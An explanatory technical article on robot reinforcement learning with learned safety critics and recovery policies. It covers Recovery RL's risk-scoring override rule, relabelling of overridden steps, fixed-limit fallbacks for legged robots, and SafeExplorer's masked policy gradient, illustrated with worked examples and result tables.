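# Learned safety critics and recovery policies for reducing failures of physical robots

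## How a safety critic and a recovery policy work together

Engineers add a learned safety critic and a learned recovery policy to a robot so that it breaks, drops and jams fewer things while it learns a task by trial and error. The safety critic estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to failure. When that estimate is too high, the recovery policy, a separate controller, takes over from the task policy, which does the actual job. The task policy can then train on the job alone. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) combined the components in this way, using a critic based on an earlier method called SQRL. Later systems for robot arms have kept the same division between task and recovery.

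### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it act and scoring the result. For example, a robot arm might have to push a wine glass to a mark near the edge of a table. The *state* at each moment is the position and speed of the gripper and the glass. In each state, a rule called the *policy* chooses an *action*, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. After each action, the training program gives a *reward*, a number that might rise as the glass nears the mark. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends at success, failure or a time limit, and the *return* is the total reward for that episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

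At the start, nobody knows which pushes work best, so the policy has to try different actions and learn from the results, which is called *exploration*. A slightly faster push may save time, but it may also send the glass over the edge.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out that capable controllers for walking robots come from hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes in which falls do no harm, whereas a fall on hardware can cause damage that a reset can't undo. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot directly on hardware, in 80-minute runs. For one of their two learning methods, they cut the initial phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. They still had to pause runs to untangle it from its cables, and once to repair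 a broken leg. Someone has to be present for this work, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Y. Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls that person's constant attention a bottleneck because fatigue, delay and cost limit how long a robot can train.

A robot can correct many errors without human help. If an arm pushing a glass stops five centimetres short of the mark, it can push again as long as the glass is still upright, but not if the glass has fallen on the floor. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intervention-requiring failure* for events such as a broken object, an item knocked out of reach or an arm damaged in a collision. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which a state is irreversible if no sequence of actions by the robot can lead back to the states in which episodes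 begin. Under this definition, the same event can be irreversible for one robot but not for another. For example, a glass that has slid 80 centimetres away is out of reach for a short arm but well within reach of a long one.

### Scoring the risk of an action

The critic learns from a single binary signal, c, which equals 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise, so a chipped glass counts the same as a smashed one. In simulation, a program can compute c from the exact positions of the objects. For hardware, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) lists force limits, forbidden zones and human annotation as sources of c. Xie and colleagues observe that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so an annotator can find the moment of failure in a recording by binary search, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the recording's length.

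From c the critic learns a risk value, Q_risk(s, a), for taking action a in state s. Thananjeyan and colleagues define it by a recursion:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and E[…] is the average over possible next states and actions, since neither the physics nor the policy is fully predictable. The discount factor γ_risk, a number between 0 and 1, makes later failures count for less than earlier ones. If the glass is already on the floor, c is 1, the factor (1 − c) is 0, and the risk is 1. If the glass is still on the table, c is 0 and the risk is the average risk at the next step multiplied by γ_risk. A failure k steps ahead therefore adds γ_risk^k times its probability to the current risk.

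The factor (1 − c) ends the sum at the first failure, which keeps the value between 0 and 1, so it behaves like a discounted probability. At γ_risk = 1, it is exactly the probability that a failure ever happens. Without this factor, a dropped glass left on the floor would count as a new failure at every step, and with γ_risk = 0.9 the total would approach 10. Ending the sum at the first failure also matches laboratory practice, where a failure ends the episode and someone has to clean up before the next one.

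The critic is a neural network. Training moves its estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the formula, which uses the network's estimate for the next step, so information about a failure spreads backward along the recording. The next action, a′, comes from whatever is controlling the robot, which in Recovery RL is the task policy and the recovery policy together. The risk of a push is therefore the risk of making that push and then continuing with the safeguards active, so it should fall as the recovery policy improves.

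### The override rule and the warning time

At every step the task policy proposes an action, a_task, and the critic scores it before the robot moves. With ε as the risk threshold, the rule is:

- if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, the robot executes the task policy's action;
- if Q_risk(s, a_task) > ε, the robot executes the recovery policy's action.

In the example, the recovery policy might draw the glass back from the edge. It is trained to keep risk low, without regard to the mark. The task policy regains control once it proposes an action that passes the test. The critic scores an action together with a state because a simpler critic that scores states alone, which Thananjeyan and colleagues considered, could trigger recovery only after the robot had reached an unsafe state.

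Suppose that γ_risk is 0.9 and the threshold ε is 0.3, and that the critic has learned from recordings in which the arm keeps pushing the glass straight at the edge, so that the fall is certain. Twelve steps before the fall, the estimated risk is 0.9^12, about 0.28, and the push goes ahead. One step later it is 0.9^11, about 0.31, and the recovery policy takes over. In general, a failure that is sure to happen triggers an override when it is fewer than ln ε / ln γ_risk steps away, about 11.4 here. At five actions a second, roughly the rate at which Li and colleagues ran their real arm, eleven steps give just over two seconds of warning.

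A score of 0.3 can mean a certain failure about eleven steps away or a one-in-three chance of failure at the next step, so it is not the same as a 30% chance of failure. A possible failure three steps away triggers an override only if its probability is above 41%.

Published settings often give much less warning than this example. The table applies the same formula to some pairs Thananjeyan and colleagues used in simulation.

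| Task | γ_risk | Threshold | Earliest override before a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 11 steps |
| Lifting a block out from among others, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
| Steering a point past obstacles, first layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Steering a point past obstacles, second layout | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |

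Designers can lengthen the warning by raising the discount factor or lowering the threshold, but both have drawbacks. When Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the critic's values in their navigation tasks, too high a discount factor spread the estimated risk over so much of the space that safe and unsafe positions became hard to tell apart. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 in the worked example would lengthen the warning to 21 steps, but an 11% chance of failure at the next step would then be almost enough to stop the arm, and so would a small error in the critic.

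### What the mistakes cost

A false alarm makes the arm back away from a harmless push, which wastes time and loses experience. Because the mark lies near the edge, an overcautious setting could keep the task policy from ever practising the pushes it needs. Shithil and Liu warn of this loss of useful exploration. A miss breaks a glass, and a person has to come and deal with it. Because a miss is so much worse, it can make sense to accept many false alarms, and Daneshmand and colleagues do so on purpose. Their walking robots hand control to a recovery controller at the border of a region that the designer has drawn conservatively, with no learned critic involved. The recovery controller fires far more often than the robots would have fallen, but it turns most would-be falls into brief, reversible interruptions.

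A robot can also fail after the critic correctly raises an alarm. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that at least 95% of the remaining failures happened with the recovery policy already in control, after the critic had raised an alarm. Some of those alarms may have come too late, since failures after a late alarm also count as failures of the recovery policy.

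Shithil and Liu set the threshold once, before the robot started practising, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs that they had set aside. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold for each task to find the best ratio of successes to failures. This is easy to do in simulation, but on a physical robot, testing each setting would cause some of the failures that the method is meant to avoid.

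### Where the training data come from

A critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so these systems begin with recordings, some of which show things going wrong under supervision. *Offline-to-online reinforcement learning* can train the task policy in the same order, first on recorded data, without moving the robot, and then by trial and error. An arm that has learned from recorded pushes starts out roughly competent and needs less wild exploration. It still explores, though, and as it improves it reaches situations that the recordings do not cover. This mismatch between training conditions and conditions in use is called *distribution shift*, and it affects the critic as much as the task policy.

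Some recordings come from a *scripted expert*, a controller that an engineer writes by hand for one task and that does not learn. To push the glass to the mark, for example, it goes behind the glass, lines up with the mark, and pushes until the glass reaches it. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a simple controller of this kind to demonstrate lifting the block. Li and colleagues use a scripted expert as a benchmark, reporting some of their returns on a scale where the expert's return is 100.

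### Why not train one careful policy?

The obvious alternative is to train a single policy and penalize it for failures. In the simplest version, the training program subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something breaks. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulator that detects damage to objects, makes the penalty proportional to the damage, and policies trained there from scratch completed over 80% of their attempts safely. Penalties can therefore produce a policy that usually avoids damage, but that figure describes the end of training, and the breakages during training were simulated.

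A *constrained Markov decision process* formalises the goal as maximising the expected return while keeping the expected total cost, here the failures, within a budget b. *Lagrangian methods* turn this into an ordinary learning problem by replacing the reward R with R − λC, where C is the cost and λ is a weight that rises during training while failures exceed the budget and falls when they are below it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, with unlimited data, this procedure converges to the best policy that stays within the budget.

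A physical robot has limited data, and its failures matter from the start of training. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) found that the Lagrangian method is easy to implement but in practice often violates the constraints during training, because the current penalty weight λ may allow an unsafe policy. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), too small a weight allows failures, while too large a weight at the outset slows learning. A good weight also takes work to find. The best fixed penalties that Thananjeyan and colleagues found for their six simulated tasks ranged from 20 to 3,000. The survey also describes a more cautious related method, constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each update so that in theory the cost can exceed its limit only slightly.

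The override avoids this trade-off because it acts before the robot moves and leaves the task reward unchanged. A policy can learn from a penalty only after a failure, or a predicted one, has entered the training data. Daneshmand and colleagues also argue that a budget suits settings where some failures are tolerable, whereas they want as few falls as possible. The two-policy design requires a second controller, and its critic needs examples of failure in advance. Shithil and Liu state that a critic and a recovery policy learned from finite data cannot guarantee zero violations.

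### Preventing a failure and repairing one

In this literature, "recovery" can mean either prevention or repair, and Li and colleagues warn that the word can mislead. Many methods with "recovery" in their name prevent failures. They step in while c is still 0 and try to keep it there, as when the robot draws the glass back from the edge. Repair starts after something has gone wrong, and it needs a way to detect the damage and a way to undo it.

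*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that a robot has to repair before continuing its task. For example, the robot may need to set a tipped cup upright before it can go on pouring, or free a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. Running the task policy again often does not help, because the obstruction is still there and most of the policy's training data show successful attempts from ordinary starting positions. The robot instead uses a separate skill, such as pushing the stuck ring down, and resumes the task only after checking that the scene is workable again. If it has no suitable skill, or the skill fails, a person demonstrates the repair and the recording becomes training data.

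Learning to repair failures also reduces how many of them need a person. Once a robot can stand a tipped cup back up, its owner no longer has to intervene. An engineer could then reasonably stop labelling a tipped cup c = 1, but not the broken glass, which the robot cannot learn to repair.

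## Recovery RL on a surgical robot

Recovery RL aims to prevent failures rather than repair them. Thananjeyan and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Stanford and Google Brain released the method in 2020 and published it in 2021. They tested it on six simulated tasks and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Later work has borrowed heavily from the design. *MESA* (2021), which adapts a safety critic to robots whose dynamics have changed, uses the same override rule and kind of recovery policy. Li and colleagues test their own critic against Recovery RL's.

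### From full resets to nearby safe states

Recovery RL relaxes an earlier idea that a robot should always be able to undo what it has done. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and a second, the reset policy, to return everything to where the episode started. Training the reset policy also produces an estimate, Q_reset(s, a), of how well a reset would go after action a in state s. If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. Whenever the estimate for a proposed action fell below a minimum, the robot did not take the action and the reset policy took over. A person had to step in only after the reset policy failed a set number of times in a row.

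In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, this method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In a simulated task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and reached a much higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues did not try it on a physical robot.

Safety often doesn't require returning all the way to the start. A glass that has moved away from the table's edge is safe where it stands, and returning it to its starting point after every near miss would waste practice time. In Recovery RL, the recovery policy retreats only to nearby states that the critic rates as safe. The robot also learns about danger earlier, because Recovery RL takes examples of dangerous states from recordings made before practice begins. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot, by contrast, cannot learn to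 avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

### Pretraining on staged failures

A person can stage failures gently, for example by tipping a glass over slowly instead of letting the robot smash it. Thananjeyan and colleagues used simple scripts instead. The surgical robot's script started the tip of the arm at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the task of lifting a block out from among others, a controller guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements near it, which made toppling likely. The surgical robot's recordings held 6,000 steps, 649 of them with a violation, while the block recordings held 20,000 steps, only 363 of them with a violation. These recordings do not have to show the robot completing the task.

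The critic and the recovery policy train on the recordings before the task policy starts to practise. Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two forms. The *model-free* form is a neural network that takes in a state s and outputs an action π_rec(s). Training adjusts the network by gradient descent, shifting the action in a direction that lowers the critic's estimate, Q_risk(s, π_rec(s)).

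The *model-based* form plans ahead. It learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk over the next H steps:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) + Q_risk(ŝ_t+1, a_t+1) + … + Q_risk(ŝ_t+H, a_t+H)

Here ŝ marks a predicted state. In tasks without images, the planner samples 400 candidate sequences, keeps the 40 best, samples new ones around them and repeats this for five rounds. The robot executes the first action of the resulting sequence and then plans again. H ranged from 5 steps in simple navigation to 15 in block lifting.

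Once practice starts, the program keeps updating the task policy, the critic and the model-free recovery policy after every step, and the dynamics model at the end of each episode.

### Relabelling the overridden steps

After an override, the program can record either the action the task policy proposed or the one the recovery policy took. Suppose the task policy proposes pushing the glass two centimetres right, towards the edge, and the recovery policy instead pulls it two centimetres left. If the program records the pull, the record shows only that pulling left moved the glass left. A task policy trained on this record learns nothing about the push it proposed, and may keep proposing it at the same spot while the recovery policy keeps pulling the glass back.

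Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore *relabel* the step by replacing the executed action with the proposed one in the task policy's training data. The data then contains a push to the right after which the glass moved left, so the task policy learns that pushing right at that spot is a poor way to reach the mark. A push to the right would not physically move the glass left, but the relabeled step correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes that push with the robot's override switched on. The critic and the recovery policy train on separate records that keep the executed action, since they have to learn what the movements really do.

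Relabelling in effect trains the task policy in a modified environment, where any proposed action above the risk threshold has the same outcome as the recovery policy's action. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out relabelling in the block task, the robot rarely succeeded.

In principle, training with the override on need not reduce final performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy that is optimal in this environment performs as well, with the override on, as the best safe policy. Their proof assumes that the override stops every action from which failure could become unavoidable, leaves all other actions alone and does not change over time. Recovery RL does not meet these assumptions, because its learned critic allows some unsafe actions and blocks some safe ones. It also keeps updating the critic,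 so the task policy's environment changes while the policy is learning.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to handle an overridden step: crediting the outcome to the proposed action or giving that action a negative reward. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty at every override improved training on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that another controller chose, can also store the executed action as if an expert had demonstrated it. Recovery RL's task policy uses an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, but it did badly when trained on executed actions. For algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own actions, relabelling can introduce a bias, which Daneshmand and colleagues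 set out to remove.

### The tasks and the competing methods

Three of the six simulated tasks involve steering a point across a plane, past obstacles in two of them and through a maze in the third. A fourth uses a maze that the policies see only as images. In the other two, a gripper has to lift a red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. In one of these, it must also avoid a second arm that sweeps back and forth through the workspace. Each method had ten runs per task, each with a different random seed.

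Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with a learner that ignored failures and with five methods that train a single policy for both task and safety, including a fixed penalty and Lagrangian relaxation. Four of these five used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mostly tests different ways of using it. The closest competitor, SQRL, also rejected risky actions, but it kept sampling from the task policy until an action passed the critic's test, and it had no recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL and gave the competitors the same values, which may have favoured their method, although they tuned the competitors' penalty weights extensively.

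The da Vinci kit was tested on a reaching task, not a surgical one. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target, from either of two starting points, without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The arms are expensive and delicate, and the cables that drive them make their movements imprecise. The policies' only input was an overhead colour image of 48 by 64 pixels, while a separate neural network detected collisions from motor currents and joint positions. The experiment compared Recovery RL with only two other methods, Lagrangian relaxation and the learner that ignored failures, and ran each method three times. Recovery RL used only its model-free recovery policy.

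### Counting successes against violations

Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by a ratio of totals over the whole of practice:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero. Suppose that robot A pushes the glass to the mark 79 times and breaks 9 glasses, for a score of 80/10 = 8. Robot B also succeeds 79 times but breaks 39 glasses, for a score of 80/40 = 2, so A makes the trade four times as efficiently. Robot C succeeds only 15 times and breaks one glass, so it gets the same score as A, 16/2 = 8, with less than a fifth of A's successes.

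Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, reports that Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in the simulated tasks and 3 times as high on the robot. An earlier version of the results, with three seeds per simulated task, put the upper end at 80 times. The score is unstable when violations are rare. After 79 successes, for example, the first violation cuts it from 80 to 40. A large multiple in the simplest navigation tasks, where Recovery RL almost never hit anything, can therefore depend on a few collisions.

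The separate counts of successes and violations mostly rule out the possibility that Recovery RL scored well by being timid, as robot C does. In simulation, it succeeded about as often as the most successful competitor, or more often, in every task except block lifting with the moving arm. In the plain block task, its model-based form had the most successes and the fewest violations. On the surgical robot, Recovery RL was generally more successful and safer than both competitors, and the learner that ignored failures never made progress from the harder starting point. An older abstract on the project page of Thananjeyan and colleagues reports a 12-fold gain on another task with the same robot, in which the arm had to reach a target while avoiding an invisible zone.

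The ratio covers only the practice period, so it leaves out the staged collisions in the recordings, which on a real robot also cause wear and take someone's time.

### Which parts matter most

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in the block task to see which mattered. Skipping the pretraining hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy once practice had begun. The robot still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and performance dropped significantly only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set contained the same share of violations, the critic had learned from about 18 violating steps. Shithil and Liu later trained their recovery policy entirely in advance, using 200 recordings in which a person steered the robot by remote control away from situations where it was about to fail.

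In both block tasks, the model-free recovery policy did much worse than the planner. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. A model-free policy moves towards whatever the critic rates as least risky, even if the rating is wrong, whereas the planner adds up ratings over 15 predicted steps, so one wrong rating has less effect. The settings may also have contributed. In the plain block task, the tuned discount factor and threshold gave the planner six steps of warning before a certain fall and the model-free policy only four.

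### Failures with and without an alarm

In the plain block task, the recovery policy was already in control during nearly all of the remaining violations, but this was not true in every task. The table gives the share of violations that happened with the recovery policy in control, as counted by Thananjeyan and colleagues. It omits the two simple navigation tasks, which had almost no violations.

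| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block, with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen as images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

A second tally in their paper gives over 80% for the task with the moving arm and under 20% for the image maze. The two tallies broadly agree on the plain maze, the plain block task and the surgical robot, so conclusions about those three are more reliable.

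Failures in the plain maze, like those in the plain block task, usually happened because the recovery policy was too weak or took over too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the alarm could alert a person instead where recovery is hard to learn. Since the warning comes only a few steps ahead, this would help only if the robot could stop safely and wait.

On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control. The critic had underestimated the risk each time, so a better recovery policy could not have prevented them. The threshold was already strict. At this task's settings, a correctly estimated 10% chance of collision at the next step would have triggered an override. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck. The critic had to estimate risk from small images after training on 6,000 recorded steps.

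### When the two policies work against each other

Even a recovery policy that prevents every collision can keep the robot from finishing its task. On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe this happening in the maze. Early in training, the task policy steers the robot straight toward a target behind a wall, the recovery policy turns it back, and the robot bounces back and forth. Later, the task policy learns to go around the wall, and the recovery policy rarely has to intervene.

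Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a robot can stay stuck like this even after training has converged. Their system, TU-Recovery, trains the critic on random movements, then trains the recovery policy against that critic before starting on the task. In simulated navigation tests, when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy pushed the robot into the risky zone and the recovery policy pushed it straight back out. Wang and colleagues call this the "adversarial phenomenon".

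Their remedy adds an auxiliary reward b to the task reward:

b(s, a) = α × f(Q_risk(s, a)) × (a · a_rec)

The function f is near 0 where the risk is low and rises towards 1 as the risk reaches the threshold. The dot product a · a_rec is positive when the task policy's action points the same way as the recovery policy's action and negative when it points the opposite way. α sets the strength of the effect. Where the risk is low, the task policy still optimizes only for the task, but where the risk is high, it gets more reward for moving as the recovery policy would.

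Wang and colleagues also tested the trained task policies with the recovery policy switched off. A policy trained without any safeguard spent an average of 15.8 steps in unsafe states. Training with the override reduced this to 8.0, and adding the auxiliary reward reduced it to 4.3 or 5.8, depending on the shape of f. The average task reward fell slightly, from 23.7 to 22.2 or 22.6. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that a policy can become dependent on the override and perform badly without it, but here the task policies had learned to avoid some unsafe states themselves.

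The benefit was smaller during training, when the override was active. The ratio of average reward to average cost rose only from 2.56 to about 2.67. The auxiliary reward could not replace the override, because a robot with the reward alone was less safe. It also partly undoes Recovery RL's separation of task learning from safety, since the task policy no longer trains on the task alone and the designer again has to choose a weight, α, to balance progress against caution.

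## Legged robots that learn with fewer falls

A legged robot learning to walk fails mostly by falling, and an engineer can list the warning signs: the body sinks, tilts or lurches sideways. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns these signs into fixed limits and uses them in place of a learned safety critic, while keeping the task policy and the recovery policy. Fixed limits avoid the errors in a learned critic's estimates, which caused the collisions of Recovery RL's surgical robot.

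### When to take over and when to hand back

The limits define a *trigger set*, the states in which the recovery policy takes control. For a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot weighing 24 kg, the recovery policy took over when the body was below 0.4 m or above 0.55 m, leaned more than about 15 degrees in any direction, moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolled faster than 0.5 radians per second. The robot counted as fallen only once its body dropped below 0.1 m, so the limits left some room to recover. Yang and colleagues chose the first version of the limits from a theory of where a robot must place its feet to avoid toppling, then adjusted the limits on a real robot while a random policy drove it.

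This rule considers only the robot's state, not the action the task policy proposes. The task policy can therefore try any action while the robot is upright and steady, and is overridden only once the robot has begun to tip.

Handing control back to the task policy is harder. If the recovery policy does this as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set, the task policy may push the robot straight back in, much as Recovery RL's maze robot bounced back and forth. The program therefore uses a simplified physics model to predict the next w steps under the task policy, and returns control only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger set. Each step lasts 0.016 seconds, so the usual setting of ten steps covers 0.16 seconds.

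The table shows how look-ahead affected training in simulation on a "catwalk" gait, in which the left and right feet land close together.

| Switching rule | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, no look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Limits, 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Limits, 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL's learned critic | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

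Looking 20 steps ahead prevented almost two-thirds of the falls and reduced the reward only slightly. When Yang and colleagues tightened the limits by halving the permitted sideways speed and roll rate, falls dropped only from 335 to 275, while the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677 because the recovery policy was in control so often.

They trained three other skills in simulation: walking with little energy, balancing on two diagonal legs, and pacing, in which the legs on the same side move together. Across the four tasks, their method averaged 48.6% fewer falls than competing methods, with similar or better rewards. Those methods included a learner that ignored falls, one that was penalized for them, and Recovery RL. The robot still fell in 2.5% of its 13,600 catwalk attempts, 7.2% of its balancing attempts and 9.5% of its pacing attempts. It fell most often when pacing, partly because the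 recovery policy used a different gait and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

Recovery RL's critic triggered the recovery policy more than four times as often as the ten-step rule did, yet the robot still fell more often. Yang and colleagues had pretrained the critic in simulation on a policy that tried to fall, so it overestimated the risk of ordinary walking. In the first batch of catwalk practice on the real robot, it kept the recovery policy in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% under the fixed limits. The robot did not fall with either method. A critic that had also learned from ordinary walking might have raised fewer false alarms, so the comparison is stronger evidence against this way of pretraining than against learned critics in general.

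### Three skills on a real robot

The hardware tests used a Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg four-legged robot. The abstract reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time, but according to Yang and colleagues' project page, the 115 minutes cover only the two-leg balance task. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the exact number of falls as four. The table combines the three accounts. Practice time covers only the time spent collecting training data, while hardware time also includes the robot's walks back to its starting position.

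| Skill | Practice time | Hardware time | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 94 min | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 87 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first batch | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 115 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four jumps in a row, from one or two |

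The robot fell four times in almost five hours. It learned the first two skills from scratch and started two-leg balance with a policy from simulation. After practice, the robot hardly needed the recovery policy for the efficient gait, but the recovery policy still controlled two-thirds of the steps in two-leg balance.

Yang and colleagues did not run full hardware comparisons because the methods without a recovery policy could not complete the ten attempts needed for a single update without falling, and Recovery RL learned too slowly. There is therefore no fall count from another method to compare with the real-robot result.

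The hardware system was also simpler than the simulated one. The team left out the look-ahead because it took too much computing time, and instead ran the recovery policy for one second after each trigger. They also replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on the real robot, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong. The task policy chose only features of the gait, such as stepping frequency and foot placement, and another conventional controller calculated the motor torques. The hardware runs show that hand-set limits and an engineered fallback can protect a learning robot, but they did not test a learned recovery policy.

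The limits still had to be set carefully. In two-leg balance, the recovery controller saves the robot by planting its feet wide apart, and it took over too late to do this when the limits were too loose. Yang notes that the team tuned some switching settings by trial and error. The fall counts cover the learning runs and exclude any falls during this tuning.

### Learning from steps the policy did not choose

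When the recovery policy takes over, Yang and colleagues relabel the step, as Recovery RL does, and also subtract 1 from the reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study whether a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one should count as part of the environment, as relabelling implies, or as part of the policy.

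Daneshmand and colleagues ask what the task policy should learn from these steps when it trains with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method for legged robots. They have tested their method, SafeExplorer, only in simulation.

PPO is *on-policy*, which means that it updates a policy using fresh data from that same policy. The reason lies in the basic formula for improving a policy by trial and error:

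∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) × R(τ) ]

θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, J(θ) is its expected return, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing θ raises a quantity fastest. The symbol τ is one complete run of states and actions, and R(τ) is its return. Each term raises the probability of an action in proportion to the run's return. The average is correct only if each action appears in the data as often as the policy would choose it.

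Overrides distort these frequencies. Suppose a robot is leaning forward, and its task policy would take a long step 90% of the time and crouch 10% of the time. The recovery policy always crouches, so the data contain a crouch every time the robot leans. If the program treats those crouches as the task policy's own choices, it counts ten times as many as the policy would have produced, and the update wrongly shifts the policy towards or away from crouching.

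*Importance sampling* is the usual correction for data from another policy. It multiplies each step's term by a weight:

w = π_θ(a | s) / π_rec(a | s)

An action that the recovery policy takes too often then counts for less. With continuous actions, such as joint angles, both quantities in the ratio are probability densities. PPO's task policy draws its actions from a bell curve, so it has a density everywhere. But many recovery controllers are deterministic. They always give the same action in the same state, so all of the probability is on that one action and there is no finite density to divide by.

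### A gradient without the overridden steps

Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the ratio altogether. In SafeExplorer, the task policy acts whenever the robot is inside a safe region around its upright posture, and a fixed recovery policy acts everywhere else. The probability of a run is then a product of four kinds of factor:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × Π_inside π_θ(a_t | s_t) × Π_outside π_rec(a_t | s_t) × Π_t P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

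The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the last product describes the physics. Neither depends on θ. The recovery policy doesn't either, because its parameters are separate and stay fixed. Only the product over steps inside the safe region changes when training adjusts θ, and differentiating it gives

∇p(τ) = p(τ) × Σ_inside ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Multiplying by the return and averaging over runs gives the *masked gradient*:

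∇J_mix(θ) = E[ Σ_inside ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) × R(τ) ]

J_mix is the expected return of the two policies working together. The sum skips every overridden step, so the calculation doesn't require the recovery policy's density, and that policy can be deterministic. The return R(τ) still covers the whole run, so if a bad action inside the safe region leads to an override and then a fall, the fall still counts against that action.

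The derivation requires that the state alone determines which policy acts. Recovery RL's critic scores the proposed action, so the chance of an override in a given state depends on θ, and the simple factorisation no longer holds. The masked gradient is therefore better suited to fixed limits like those on the A1 than to the critic-based rule.

The bias that Daneshmand and colleagues attribute to relabelling should be mild when the trigger depends only on the state. On steps where the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's proposed action has no effect on what happens next, so the terms for those steps in the basic formula average to zero and add only noise. Treating the recovery policy's executed actions as the task policy's own is the more serious error.

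The team also tested importance sampling, using a random recovery policy so that the importance ratio would exist. On one simulated robot, the recovery policy's actions were so unlike the task policy's that the variance of the weighted gradient reached about 8 trillion times that of the masked gradient. Capping the weights at 10 made training possible, but another robot trained this way earned 40% less reward than with masking.

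### Valuing overrides and copying good recoveries

PPO also trains a *value network*, which estimates the return still to come from each state. It is not a safety critic. During an override the task policy has no influence, and the value network has to learn how a stretch of someone else's behaviour will turn out. If the physics and the recovery policy are both deterministic, that stretch can unfold in only one way, and Daneshmand and colleagues replace the network's estimate with a formula:

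- if the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, V(s_t) = γ^k × V(s_t+k);
- if it falls at the k-th step, V(s_t) = γ^(k−1) × r_end.

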